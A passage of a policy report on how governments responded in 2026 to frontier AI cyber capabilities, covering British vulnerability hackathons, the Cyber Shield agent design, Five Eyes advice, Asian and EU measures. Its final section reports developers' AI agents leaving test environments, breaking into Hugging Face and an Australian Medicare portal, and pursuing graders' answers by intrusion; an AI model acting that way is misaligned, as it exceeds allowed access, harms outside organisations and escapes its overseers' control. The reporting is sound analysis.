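The hackathons moved quickly partly because the code was already public. British government teams publish new source code unless they have a good reason not to, and they review it before publication. They could therefore send it to an outside AI company with little further checking. Attackers can read public code too, so it makes sense to search it for vulnerabilities before they do. Sharing is harder for India's CERT-In, which keeps sensitive data away from Mythos.

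GC3 plans a second phase with more departments, more models and closed-source code. The closed-source code will be a much better test, because departments will have to decide what an American company may see.

Departments also needed a working process for installing patches and people who could judge a finding. According to the case study, finding a flaw is different from fixing it, and patching still depends on human review.

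GC3 concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. It cites AISI's research that many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code if the task is well designed, and says the hackathons supported this. If so, the American order against Anthropic's newest models, which came on the day GC3 published, did less harm to this kind of work than ministers feared. But the hackathons tested the idea only loosely, because the teams used different tools on different code and changed their methods each week, and GC3 published no comparison between models. Scanning is also the easier half of the job. Mythos's clearest lead was in writing exploits, which help a department show that a flaw is urgent.

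### The count grows

Officials have since given larger totals. Narayan's October figure of more than a thousand across two pilots was for "potential" vulnerabilities, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In December a DCMS spokesperson confirmed a newspaper report of more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, found in a pilot called Project Dromos (CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*). Project Dromos seems to include the hackathons, because the newspaper also described a flaw very similar to the one on GitHub.

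| Date (2026) | Total | Where | What officials said about repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 407 findings | Public code of nine organisations | All critical ones fixed |
| 12 October | Over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities | Two pilots across government systems | Pilots helped to "identify and fix" them |
| 1 December | Over 1,300 vulnerabilities | 18 departments | All critical ones fixed |

None of these totals is broken down by severity, so it is unclear how many flaws "all critical ones" covers. Officials have not said how many of the less serious flaws remain open, how long repairs took or how many staff worked on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that departments had patched the 400-odd flaws from the hackathons, but GC3 claimed this only for the critical ones.

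DCMS also announced £24 million to expand the work. That is more than 1,800 times the hackathons' token bill, which suggests that the government expects most of the cost to come from people, repairs and harder systems.

The pilots have not removed all the flaws from government code. In November a researcher found more than 100 serious ones, according to *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026). Some may be in code that GC3's teams never searched.

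### From 50 days to eight

The Vulnerability Monitoring Service continuously scans the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of weakness. When it finds one, it alerts the owner, explains how to fix the problem and follows up until it is fixed. Public bodies fix about 400 confirmed flaws a month this way, according to Help Net Security's *UK reduces cyberattack fix times from two months to eight days* (2026).

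The cut in fix times from 50 days to eight that Narayan reported in October applies only to weaknesses in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. DSIT's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, published in February, explains that attackers can use such a weakness to send visitors from a real government site to a fake one. The Record reported that the median fix time for other flaws fell only from 53 days to 32.

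DNS repairs are probably quicker because the owner often only has to correct or delete an entry, with no new software to test. According to Computer Weekly, the correction can still take up to 72 hours to spread across the internet, so a few visitors may keep reaching the fake site during that time.

Suppose that an attacker can use a weakness from day one. At the median, the attacker used to have 50 days to use a DNS weakness and now has eight. For other flaws the attacker still has 32. If there is the same chance *p* each day that somebody attacks, then over *d* days

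chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*

| Daily chance of attack | DNS, 50 days | DNS, 8 days | Other flaws, 53 days | Other flaws, 32 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 8% | 41% | 28% |
| 5% | 92% | 34% | 93% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The daily chances are invented, but the pattern holds whichever values are chosen. Faster repair helps a great deal against attackers who take weeks to reach a particular council or hospital, but hardly at all against one who scans the whole internet on the first day, which AI makes easier. The table is a rough guide, because it treats every repair as taking exactly the median time. If the government measures repair time from when the scanner notices a weakness, the real exposure is longer than the table assumes.

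The service also cannot scan machines not connected to the internet, and a scanner that looks for known types of weakness will probably miss a new type. Stephen Fewer of the security firm Rapid7, quoted by Professional Security, wants the government to take critical applications and their control pages off the public internet. That protects them immediately, whether or not the flaw is known.

### The plan for Cyber Shield

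Dan Jarvis, the security minister, proposed a "national cyber shield" in a speech in Glasgow in April, soon after the Mythos announcement. He said Britain could not protect its central institutions just by buying off-the-shelf products, and asked AI companies to help build something new (Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*). In May GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the shield would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

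The NCSC set out the design of Cyber Shield on 7 July. Security teams already divide into a red team, which plays the attacker, and a blue team, which defends. Under Cyber Shield, red AI agents would look for weaknesses in a network and blue AI agents would defend it in real time, within limits set by the network's owner, the government or a regulator. The owner would stay in control of the agents on its own systems.

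Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* details the six functions that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the system needs. A hypothetical attack on a water company shows what each function would do.

| Function | In the water company's case |
|---|---|
| Reliable agents that can explain their actions | Engineers can see why an agent closed a remote login page, and trust it to do so again |
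| Federated agents that cooperate securely | The company's agent accepts a warning from a national agent after checking that it is genuine |
| Automated discovery and repair | A red agent finds a flaw in the login page and a blue agent fixes it |
| Sharing across organisations | Other water companies' agents learn to look for the same flaw |
| Scanning of critical internet addresses | The NCSC counts how many similar login pages are open across the country |
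| Rapid national action | An automated process blocks the web domain the attacker is using |

Only part of the planned Cyber Shield exists. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the NCSC already scans British networks automatically in some form, but nobody has a system that can fix flaws fully autonomously. The NCSC admitted that some functions will need "significant progress in research". GC3's hackathons showed that models can do much of the work of finding flaws, while people check the results and departments make the repairs.

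The NCSC also names technical conditions, which ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* lists as data, identity, reliability, security and compliance. Identity matters because an intruder who could pass off their own software as a blue agent would have permission to change live systems, and one who could forge a shared warning might trick hundreds of organisations into blocking something they need.

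The July plan began with trials among defenders in government and critical sectors, then moved to products that companies could sell widely. It had no dates or budget. By November, according to techUK, Cyber Shield was a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the platform and data and industry builds the tools. The October Budget gave the first phase £60 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that £25 million of this is a fund for British innovators, and that officials will look into a "sandbox" where companies could try the tools under relaxed or supervised rules.

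### When the defender breaks something

Security specialists mostly support Cyber Shield's aim but doubt it can be delivered. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs makes the bluntest case in Lagonsin (2026), *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*. He points to National Audit Office findings that nearly a third of government IT is outdated, and to a government-commissioned study in which the routers between office and industrial networks went unpatched because neither team thought it owned them. He says an agent cannot repair a machine that nobody knows is there. The NCSC's scanning partly addresses this problem because it can find forgotten machines that face the internet, but it cannot find a forgotten router inside a power station.

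Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse told Computer Weekly that organisations are mostly breached because of weak passwords, poor configuration and bad processes, many of which an agent would not flag. The NCSC's findings on successful attacks support his account of the causes. But an agent could plausibly catch some of these weaknesses, such as a login page without multi-factor authentication. Pete Luban of AttackIQ agrees that basic weaknesses come first but thinks defenders cannot wait until AI attacks are mature.

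The hardest objection to answer is that automated defences could themselves cause harm. Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warns that in hospitals, public services and industrial plants "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself." An attacker loses little if their agent crashes a machine by mistake, but a defensive agent that restarts a pump controller at the wrong moment could cut off a town's water. The NCSC's September blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* makes a similar point, arguing that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can.

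The NCSC's answer is to leave owners in control and start with small trials. That deals with the danger but slows the response. If the water company insists on approving every change, its blue agent works no faster than the engineer on call, and the main argument for Cyber Shield was that engineers are too slow. A sensible owner would probably let an agent take actions that are easy to undo, such as blocking a domain, and keep a person in charge of patches to the pumps. Ferguson likewise thinks AI is best at giving defenders a clear view of their networks, sorting alerts and intervening early. Under this approach, Cyber Shield would speed up detection and blocking much more than patching, although slow patching was the problem GC3 ran into.

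Sharing is also difficult because one company's agent can warn another's only if the first company discloses details of its own weakness. Luban says the biggest challenge is getting government, infrastructure operators and industry to share in a way they trust. Ferguson adds that somebody must be accountable for what an automated system decides. The NCSC addresses trust through the federated design, in which each organisation controls its own agents and the agents communicate securely. That design does not settle who pays if an agent acts on a false warning and shuts down a port.

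The NCSC calls the system "sovereign", even though it wants frontier AI companies as partners. The strongest models are American, and the US government has already cut off access to one of them. According to a commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank, most organisations are likely to rely on frontier firms' tools in the short term, and avoiding dependence is a longer-term question for government and infrastructure. GC3's finding about near-frontier models suggests a partial solution. If the agents can run on several models, Britain can switch when it loses one, though the agents would lose some ability.

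Funding is less of a problem than it was in July, but £60 million will not equip every water company. Michael Adjei of the security firm Illumio doubts that public bodies and infrastructure operators can keep paying for AI on this scale.

### The October programme and a late plan

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan put three ministers in charge of the urgent defensive use of frontier AI: himself, Jarvis and the cyber minister at DCMS. They are to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do, protect essential systems and improve the response to new threats. Jarvis also leads a wider cross-government programme against cyber attacks.

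ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She was right about legal protections, her main subject. Funding for cyber defence followed within weeks. Besides the £60 million for Cyber Shield, the Budget gave £70 million to a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre at the NCSC, which will use AI to look for flaws.

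NERV is meant to reduce exposure across the country, so it should reach well beyond the government systems that GC3 and the monitoring service cover. Each would still produce lists of flaws for others to fix. Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that NERV and Cyber Shield depend more on execution than on technology. He cites a warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, that decades of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations exposed.

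The National Cyber Action Plan should tie this work together. It covers the wider economy, unlike the Government Cyber Action Plan, which is for the public sector. The government first meant to publish the national plan, as a strategy, by the end of 2025. In April the Cabinet Office promised it for the summer, but a July launch fell through when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials then aimed for mid-November and, after another delay, for 9 December. Martin's sources say the details that matter will be in the plan's timetable for carrying out its measures.

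The delay became more awkward on 30 November, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there were signs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and ordered a review of the government's cyber defences. On 3 December the Cabinet Office was still promising the plan for later that month. The main measures so far, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, are a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure, and a duty on medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks. Both need legislation, which the government intends to include in its National Security Bill. Martin expects that bill next year.

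## Other governments: the Five Eyes, Asia and Europe

Britain could at least consult its own testers, because AISI had tested Mythos in its exercises by mid-April. Most governments had neither a comparable institute nor a leading AI company on their territory. They could press domestic companies to patch faster, set rules for software sold in their markets, and ask Anthropic and OpenAI for access. The smaller countries mostly gave advice. Japan tightened its supervision of critical infrastructure, and binding EU laws happened to take effect within the same few months.

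### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber agencies published a joint call to action, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. The signatories were Nick Andersen of CISA and David Imbordino of the NSA for the United States, Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC, Stephanie Crowe of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, Rajiv Gupta of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and Catriona Robinson of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. The four centres outside the US are each part of their country's signals intelligence agency, so their staff may know more about unreleased models than they can tell the companies they advise.

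The six expected frontier models to exceed what industry was anticipating and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They gave no evidence or probability for this, unlike the NCSC in its earlier forecasts. The forecast has still held up well, and OpenAI issued its warning about Astra's cyber abilities less than seven weeks later.

The statement asks company boards and executives to give their security chiefs authority and money, and to check that their defences would work in a real incident. It also recommends five practical actions, which the signatories admit "are not new".

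The statement includes vendors in a general appeal to industry but asks nothing of AI developers in particular. It does not ask them to warn national centres before releasing a stronger model, let the centres test it, or share its logs after an attack. The omission is striking because Washington had ordered Anthropic ten days earlier to keep its newest models from foreigners, and on 22 June no customer in any of the five countries could use them. The agencies mostly give advice and could not have imposed a duty on Anthropic, and the two American signatories could hardly have criticised their own government's order. But they could all have asked for early warning, which every one of them would need.

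### Is ordinary hygiene enough?

Cyber hygiene means routine precautions, such as installing patches and requiring more than a password to log in. All five actions are cyber hygiene, and they work differently depending on who knows about the flaw.

| Action the agencies advise | Against a publicly known flaw | Against a flaw only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Connect fewer systems to the internet | Protects a machine until the patch goes in | Protects it equally well |
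| Patch faster | Removes the flaw, if there is a patch | No effect |
| Deal with systems that their makers no longer support | Essential, because no patch will come | Helps if the old system is isolated |
| Tighten logins and permissions | Limits how far an intruder gets | Same |
| Rehearse the response to a break-in | Shortens the disruption | Same |

Four of the five therefore do some good even against a zero-day, though mostly by limiting the damage.

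The NCSC still traces most successful attacks to familiar weaknesses, which supports the advice. Even Astra did not break into a fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. NCSC New Zealand calls the fundamentals "the most effective defence" and warns of a "vulnerability storm" in which frontier AI mainly speeds up the consequences of existing neglect.

Some South Korean specialists were less confident. Financial News' *AI Hacks AI" ... Security Shaken by Mythos* (2026) reported in April that experts thought tight access rights and manual patching could not stop intelligent AI-powered attacks. It cites a report in which NAVER Cloud argues that controlling a network's boundary no longer blocks sophisticated threats. NAVER Cloud sells an alternative to running one's own network, so its argument deserves somewhat less weight. Mandiant's figures on attacks that come before the patch are better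 evidence for the same view. In November the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also warned that AI was shortening the time to exploitation, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

Organisations have heard this advice for years and not followed it. In Verizon's data, patching hardly sped up between 2023 and 2025. Another statement telling executives to patch quickly is unlikely to change that by itself.

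Hygiene is probably enough for most organisations against most attackers, provided they carry it out within days rather than weeks. It cannot stop an attacker with a good zero-day, and the signatories acknowledge that "breaches will occur." An operator's best remaining protection is the ability to work while disconnected from outside networks. For example, a water company that can run its pumps offline for a week does not have to patch before an attack. CISA advises operators to plan for disconnecting deliberately, keep supplying the service while disconnected, and restore damaged systems before reconnecting. Japan's government passed this guidance on to its own operators.

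### Singapore, New Zealand and Australia

Singapore was among the first to act. Its Cyber Security Agency published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* on 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos and eleven days before CERT-In's equivalent. The agency had seen no sign that anyone was misusing such models. It wrote that the models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours, which suggests it was relying on other people's tests.

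The advisory separates immediate steps from longer-term ones, so it is more useful to a busy engineer than the Five Eyes text. The immediate steps are to fix serious flaws on machines that face the internet and delete unused accounts. Companies should also let only approved internet addresses reach systems that cannot support a second login check. Finally, they should find any test and development systems that are open to the internet and disconnect those they cannot lock down, because these systems are easy to forget and an AI agent scanning a whole network will not overlook them.

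The longer-term steps include dividing networks into small segments, so that an intruder who gets into one cannot move freely, and watching for activity too fast to be human. The agency also recommends keeping an up-to-date list of every machine and using AI tools to find weak settings. These steps are guidance, and the advisory sets no deadlines.

New Zealand issued separate guidance for government bodies and for everyone else. Its 4 June guidance told government bodies that they did not need the strongest models. Most of that document came from Australia, where the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Signals Directorate, the parent of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, had already issued a policy advisory on readiness for frontier AI. New Zealand's guidance relies on a set of minimum security standards, which agencies that answer to the government's chief information security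 officer will have to adopt and others may choose to.

Nineteen days later, when it joined the Five Eyes statement, New Zealand's NCSC announced that it was using frontier models itself and working with their providers. Its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) does not name the models. Anthropic had switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone by then, so the centre must have had other models or earlier versions. This use does not contradict its advice to ministries, because ministries, unlike the centre, do not have to warn the country what a new model can do. The centre was also talking to vendors that had tested the models, which lets a small country learn something about them without having access.

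Canada's cyber centre put its name to the same advice in June.

### Japan's mirror

Japanese officials first addressed AI threats to finance. On 24 April the finance minister discussed them with the heads of the Financial Services Agency, the Bank of Japan, the stock exchange group and the largest banks (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026). The ruling party had issued emergency proposals on cyber defence, and on 12 May the Financial Services Agency reportedly asked financial firms to act urgently.

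On 18 May Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates policy from the Cabinet Secretariat, held the first meeting of the ministries concerned and launched a package called Project YATA-Shield. The name stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and also refers to the Yata mirror, one of Japan's imperial treasures, because officials wanted a true reflection of the threat. The package combines warnings to operators, staff training, research, technical help from Japan's AI safety institute, and closer ties with foreign governments and large technology companies. Measures would start in finance and spread to other sectors.

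Nine government bodies signed *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), a warning to operators of critical infrastructure from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office. It cites AISI's evaluation of Mythos as new evidence that operators need basic protections: regular updates, firm access control, careful configuration and thorough logs. It advises operators to expect many flaws to need attention at the same time and to rank them by how harmful, exploitable and disruptive to the business each would be. Because taking a system down to patch it is a business decision as well as a technical one, it recommends settling in advance who makes that decision and how. With such a plan, a hospital would not have to debate during an emergency whether to disconnect its payment system.

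These were requests, but the ministries announced that they would check whether operators had complied. They also restated the reporting procedure. An operator that detects an incident, or early signs of one, tells the ministry responsible for its sector, which passes the report to the National Cybersecurity Office. The police also ask for a report. Going through a ministry takes extra time, but every report ends up in one office that can compare an attack on a hospital with one on a bank. In India, the hospital and the bank might file with several bodies.

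*対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, summarises the separate warnings the government sent to its own agencies and to software vendors. Agencies face audits. Vendors should use powerful AI to remove flaws before they release a product, and afterwards to find remaining flaws and get patches to customers sooner. This advice is more specific than the Five Eyes statement, which has only a general line about secure design for software developers.

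The more lasting change came on 31 July, when the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, adopted a unified standard for critical infrastructure. A law firm's bulletin, *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (Shimizu and Ishikawa, 2026), identifies three weaknesses that the standard should correct. Sectors had set their own levels of protection, with no common minimum. The government had listed critical sectors but not the individual companies in them, so it could not track progress properly. And some companies that Japan's economic security law treats as essential had fallen outside the scheme.

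Under the standard, ministries must draw up a plan about once a year for each of 16 sectors and name the operators it covers. They must also make sure that each sector's safety rules address a common list of subjects, including backups, supplier risks and attacks that AI has made faster or larger. The standard is aimed mainly at ministries and affects companies through the rules those ministries write. Officials expected it to take effect in October after a public consultation.

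On the same day, the headquarters adopted a policy on threat hunting, which means searching one's own systems for intruders without waiting for an alarm. The government will offer training and its own analysis of attackers' methods to public bodies, critical operators, and private companies whose data would cause grave harm if leaked. Security hygiene is weak against zero-days, and threat hunting addresses this better than any patching target does, because hunters look for an intruder's behaviour and don't need to know which flaw let them in.

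Japan also got access to Mythos, at least briefly. The government and several financial institutions were among about 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital affairs and cybersecurity, called the access "a major step forward". Officials would not say whether any power or water company had it. The American order came ten days after the expansion.

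In mid-July the cabinet used its new AI strategy, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026), to tell organisations to find and correct flaws with highly capable frontier AI, and to warn against depending too much on any one country or company. The plan applies that warning to the government's own AI service, GENAI, which 180,000 officials use and which should let them change models when necessary. Being able to switch is a sensible precaution for drafting documents, but for finding flaws in a power company's code, Japan would be choosing among a few models, nearly all American or Chinese. OpenAI had also signalled that it would supply Japan. Access to two American developers protects against a dispute with one of them, but not against a US government order covering both.

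### South Korea's control tower

South Korea had already assigned leadership in March 2025, when it set up a consultative group on AI and national security, with the National Security Office, part of the president's office, as "control tower". The National Intelligence Service, which oversees the country's cybersecurity, became the lead coordinating agency, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*. India was still debating whether it needed a single command.

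In May 2026 South Korea's National Security Office called the ministries together over AI-enabled attacks and set up a joint response team of technical experts, who would share information about flaws and coordinate a quick response. The source, OECD's *South Korean Government Launches Joint Response Team for AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), is a short AI-generated summary that gives no details of the team's size or legal powers.

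Other parts of the South Korean government took on their own sectors. On 22 May the vice chairman of the Financial Services Commission met security chiefs from large financial companies to discuss Mythos. *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks* (Financial Services Commission, 2026) describes measures to get these companies to use more AI, for defence and for new services. A week later the science ministry announced a draft plan for private companies (Digital Today, *Government launches public-private response system for hacker-grade AI cyber threats*). From June the ministry would build a national framework for cybersecurity governance, watch large companies more closely and help small ones with basic security (Lee, 2026, *South Korea takes multilayered approach to AI-powered cyberattacks*).

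A control tower that has existed since 2025 should speed up decisions about who leads in a crisis. But the science ministry's plan to start work on a governance framework in June suggests that the arrangement did not yet cover much of the private sector, where most of the targets are.

### The EU's duty to report

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report flaws that attackers are using and severe security incidents affecting their products. Organisations that support open-source projects will have a similar duty as far as they take part in developing such products. Most of the Act will not apply until December 2027.

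ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) sets out the timetable, which starts when the manufacturer learns of the attack. Suppose the manufacturer of the X-ray program learns on day 30 that a criminal is exploiting the flaw. It must send an early warning by day 31 and a fuller notification, with a first assessment, by day 33. If the patch is ready on day 60, the final report is due by day 74.

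The maker files each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report usually goes first to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the EU member state where the maker has its main place of business, and ENISA sees it at the same time. That team passes it without delay to the CSIRTs of other member states where the product is on sale. If the X-ray program is made in Ireland and used in Poland, the Polish team should hear about the attacks within about a day of the maker learning of them. It could then tell hospitals to take the program off the network a month before there is a patch.

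Gold Eagle has no such power, since nobody has to tell it anything. The EU's duty is much narrower, however, because it does not apply to a flaw that a researcher or an AI model has found but no attacker has used. Most of the 2026 surge in flaws therefore never reaches the platform, which keeps the volume manageable. If attackers exploit 1.4 percent of published flaws, the 100,222 that VulnCheck had counted by mid-November would produce about 1,400 cases, some involving products not on sale in the EU. The duty also falls on the maker of the flawed product, so the developer of the model that the criminal used has nothing to report under it.

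The platform shares Gold Eagle's main weakness, because it collects details of unpatched flaws that attackers already know how to use in one place. The response team that first receives a report may delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, under conditions set by a Commission regulation. Each delay protects the details but keeps them from hospitals in other countries that could have acted on them.

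### The AI Office and access to the models

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers over frontier models than any body in Britain or the United States. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, including cyber misuse. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), if a developer breaks these rules, the Commission can request information or access to the model for evaluation, require the developer to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market.

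Using those powers takes expertise, and the Commission concedes that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It plans to set up a European evaluation body in 2027. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36.

The powers are also poorly suited to gaining access to a model that its developer withholds from Europeans, because a threat to remove it from the European market puts little pressure on a developer that is not offering it there.

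ENISA got access to Mythos by negotiating with Anthropic. OpenAI was quicker, granting the Commission access to a new model in the spring, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, citing short notice. In May, 30 members from six political groups called for ENISA to have the model, and a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began. Anthropic proposed access late that month and agreed to it in principle in June. The American order followed, and talks about what ENISA could do with the model continued all summer.

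By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It had Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, while Mythos had taken five months from Anthropic's first announcement. ENISA may use Mythos only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission has not said whether pressure from Brussels secured the access, and neither it nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA received. ENISA wants access to learn how well a model defends networks, whereas the AI Office, as the regulator, needs it to judge whether the developer has controlled the risks.

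The Commission's July plan is meant to shorten the next negotiation, but The Record reports that it has no legal force and comes with no new legislation. Its main promise is a blueprint, due by the end of 2026, with criteria for which European authorities, utilities and security firms should get restricted models. Developers would not have to follow the blueprint. It should also set out how the EU will respond if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will look into buying access jointly with member states. Euronews (2026) described the plan as evidence of dependence, with Brussels reduced to negotiating with the US.

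ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also building a secure platform for testing models on simulated infrastructure, due by the same date. Participants will bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so a Portuguese hospital group with no access to Mythos could not test it there. The plan's more modest advice is more useful to such organisations. It suggests they start now with AI tools already on sale or free to download, and fix the flaws they find. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a campaign to secure critical open-source software, which would help the volunteers who have struggled most with the rise in reports.

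| Government | Lead body | Powers it has used | Access to frontier models | Main action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | Advice | – | Advisory of 15 April |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | Advice, and minimum standards for some agencies | Using unnamed frontier models by 23 June | Guidance for government bodies, 4 June |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre, in the Australian Signals Directorate | Policy advice to government bodies | – | Advisory that New Zealand adapted |
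| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Advice | – | Five Eyes statement, 22 June |
| Japan | National Cybersecurity Office | Requests to operators with follow-up checks, audits of agencies, a standard for ministries to apply | Mythos for the government and some financial firms from early June, before the US order | Project YATA-Shield, 18 May; unified standard, 31 July |
| South Korea | National Security Office, with the National Intelligence Service coordinating | Convening ministries | – | Joint response team, May |
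| EU | ENISA and national response teams for flaws, AI Office for models | Compulsory reports within 24 hours; fines and recalls available against AI developers | ENISA testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra since September | Reporting duty from 11 September |

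## When the intruder was a developer's own AI agent

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, including government ones. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. In most cases the companies were testing the agents, often for hacking skill, and the agents went beyond the systems set aside for the test. The damage was mostly small. National cyber centres had prepared for criminals and foreign spies, and in most of these cases they did not know about the intrusion until the developer disclosed it.

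| Where the agents went | Earliest known date (2026) | Who discovered it | When a government heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, an AI platform | 11 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July | 5 days at most |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI | 10 September | 83 days |
| Companies that Anthropic's models entered | January | Anthropic | No published date | – |
| Websites of US public bodies | 18 July | Anthropic | Week of 9 October | About 80 days |
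| Indian companies and government bodies | No published date | Mostly the developers | No published date; CERT-In went public on 15 October | – |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. Over the weekend of 11 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability ran commands on dozens of its servers while searching for answers to the test. OpenAI's account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the agents gained full control of one server and obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer OpenAI's marking system checked for, but kept going because they had read that a stricter version existed.

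Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no sign of tampering with its public models. By then the company had notified law enforcement, without knowing whose AI agents were responsible.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI made the connection on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July started its investigation, which linked the two events the next day. OpenAI went public on 21 July. On either account, the FBI had a report of an attack by persons unknown before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", but The Record's *OpenAI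 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

The investigation also ran into a problem that any cyber centre could face. Hugging Face wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but the commercial frontier models refused because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Even a centre with negotiated access to the strongest American models would do well to keep a weaker model ready on its own computers, unless the developer has switched off those refusals for it.

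### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered a statistics portal that Services Australia, a government agency, runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal holds totals rather than patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) lists the national health statistics institute, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales as other bodies whose systems may have been affected.

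It took 92 days for the news to reach the people who coordinate Australia's response to cyber attacks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and texts tabled in parliament, and it falls into three parts:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 29 |
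| From the email until the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator knew | 9 |

OpenAI told the government that it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the intrusion, Mynavi News reports. Altman may not have known about it.

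The email reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it during their daily check the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw by 15 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, disclosed the breach on 23 September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

The Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the country's cyber centre, had meanwhile commented on the Hugging Face affair. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reported its advice on 27 July. By then, more than five weeks had passed since an agent from the same company had been inside an Australian government system, and apparently nobody in Canberra knew.

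### Anthropic's models

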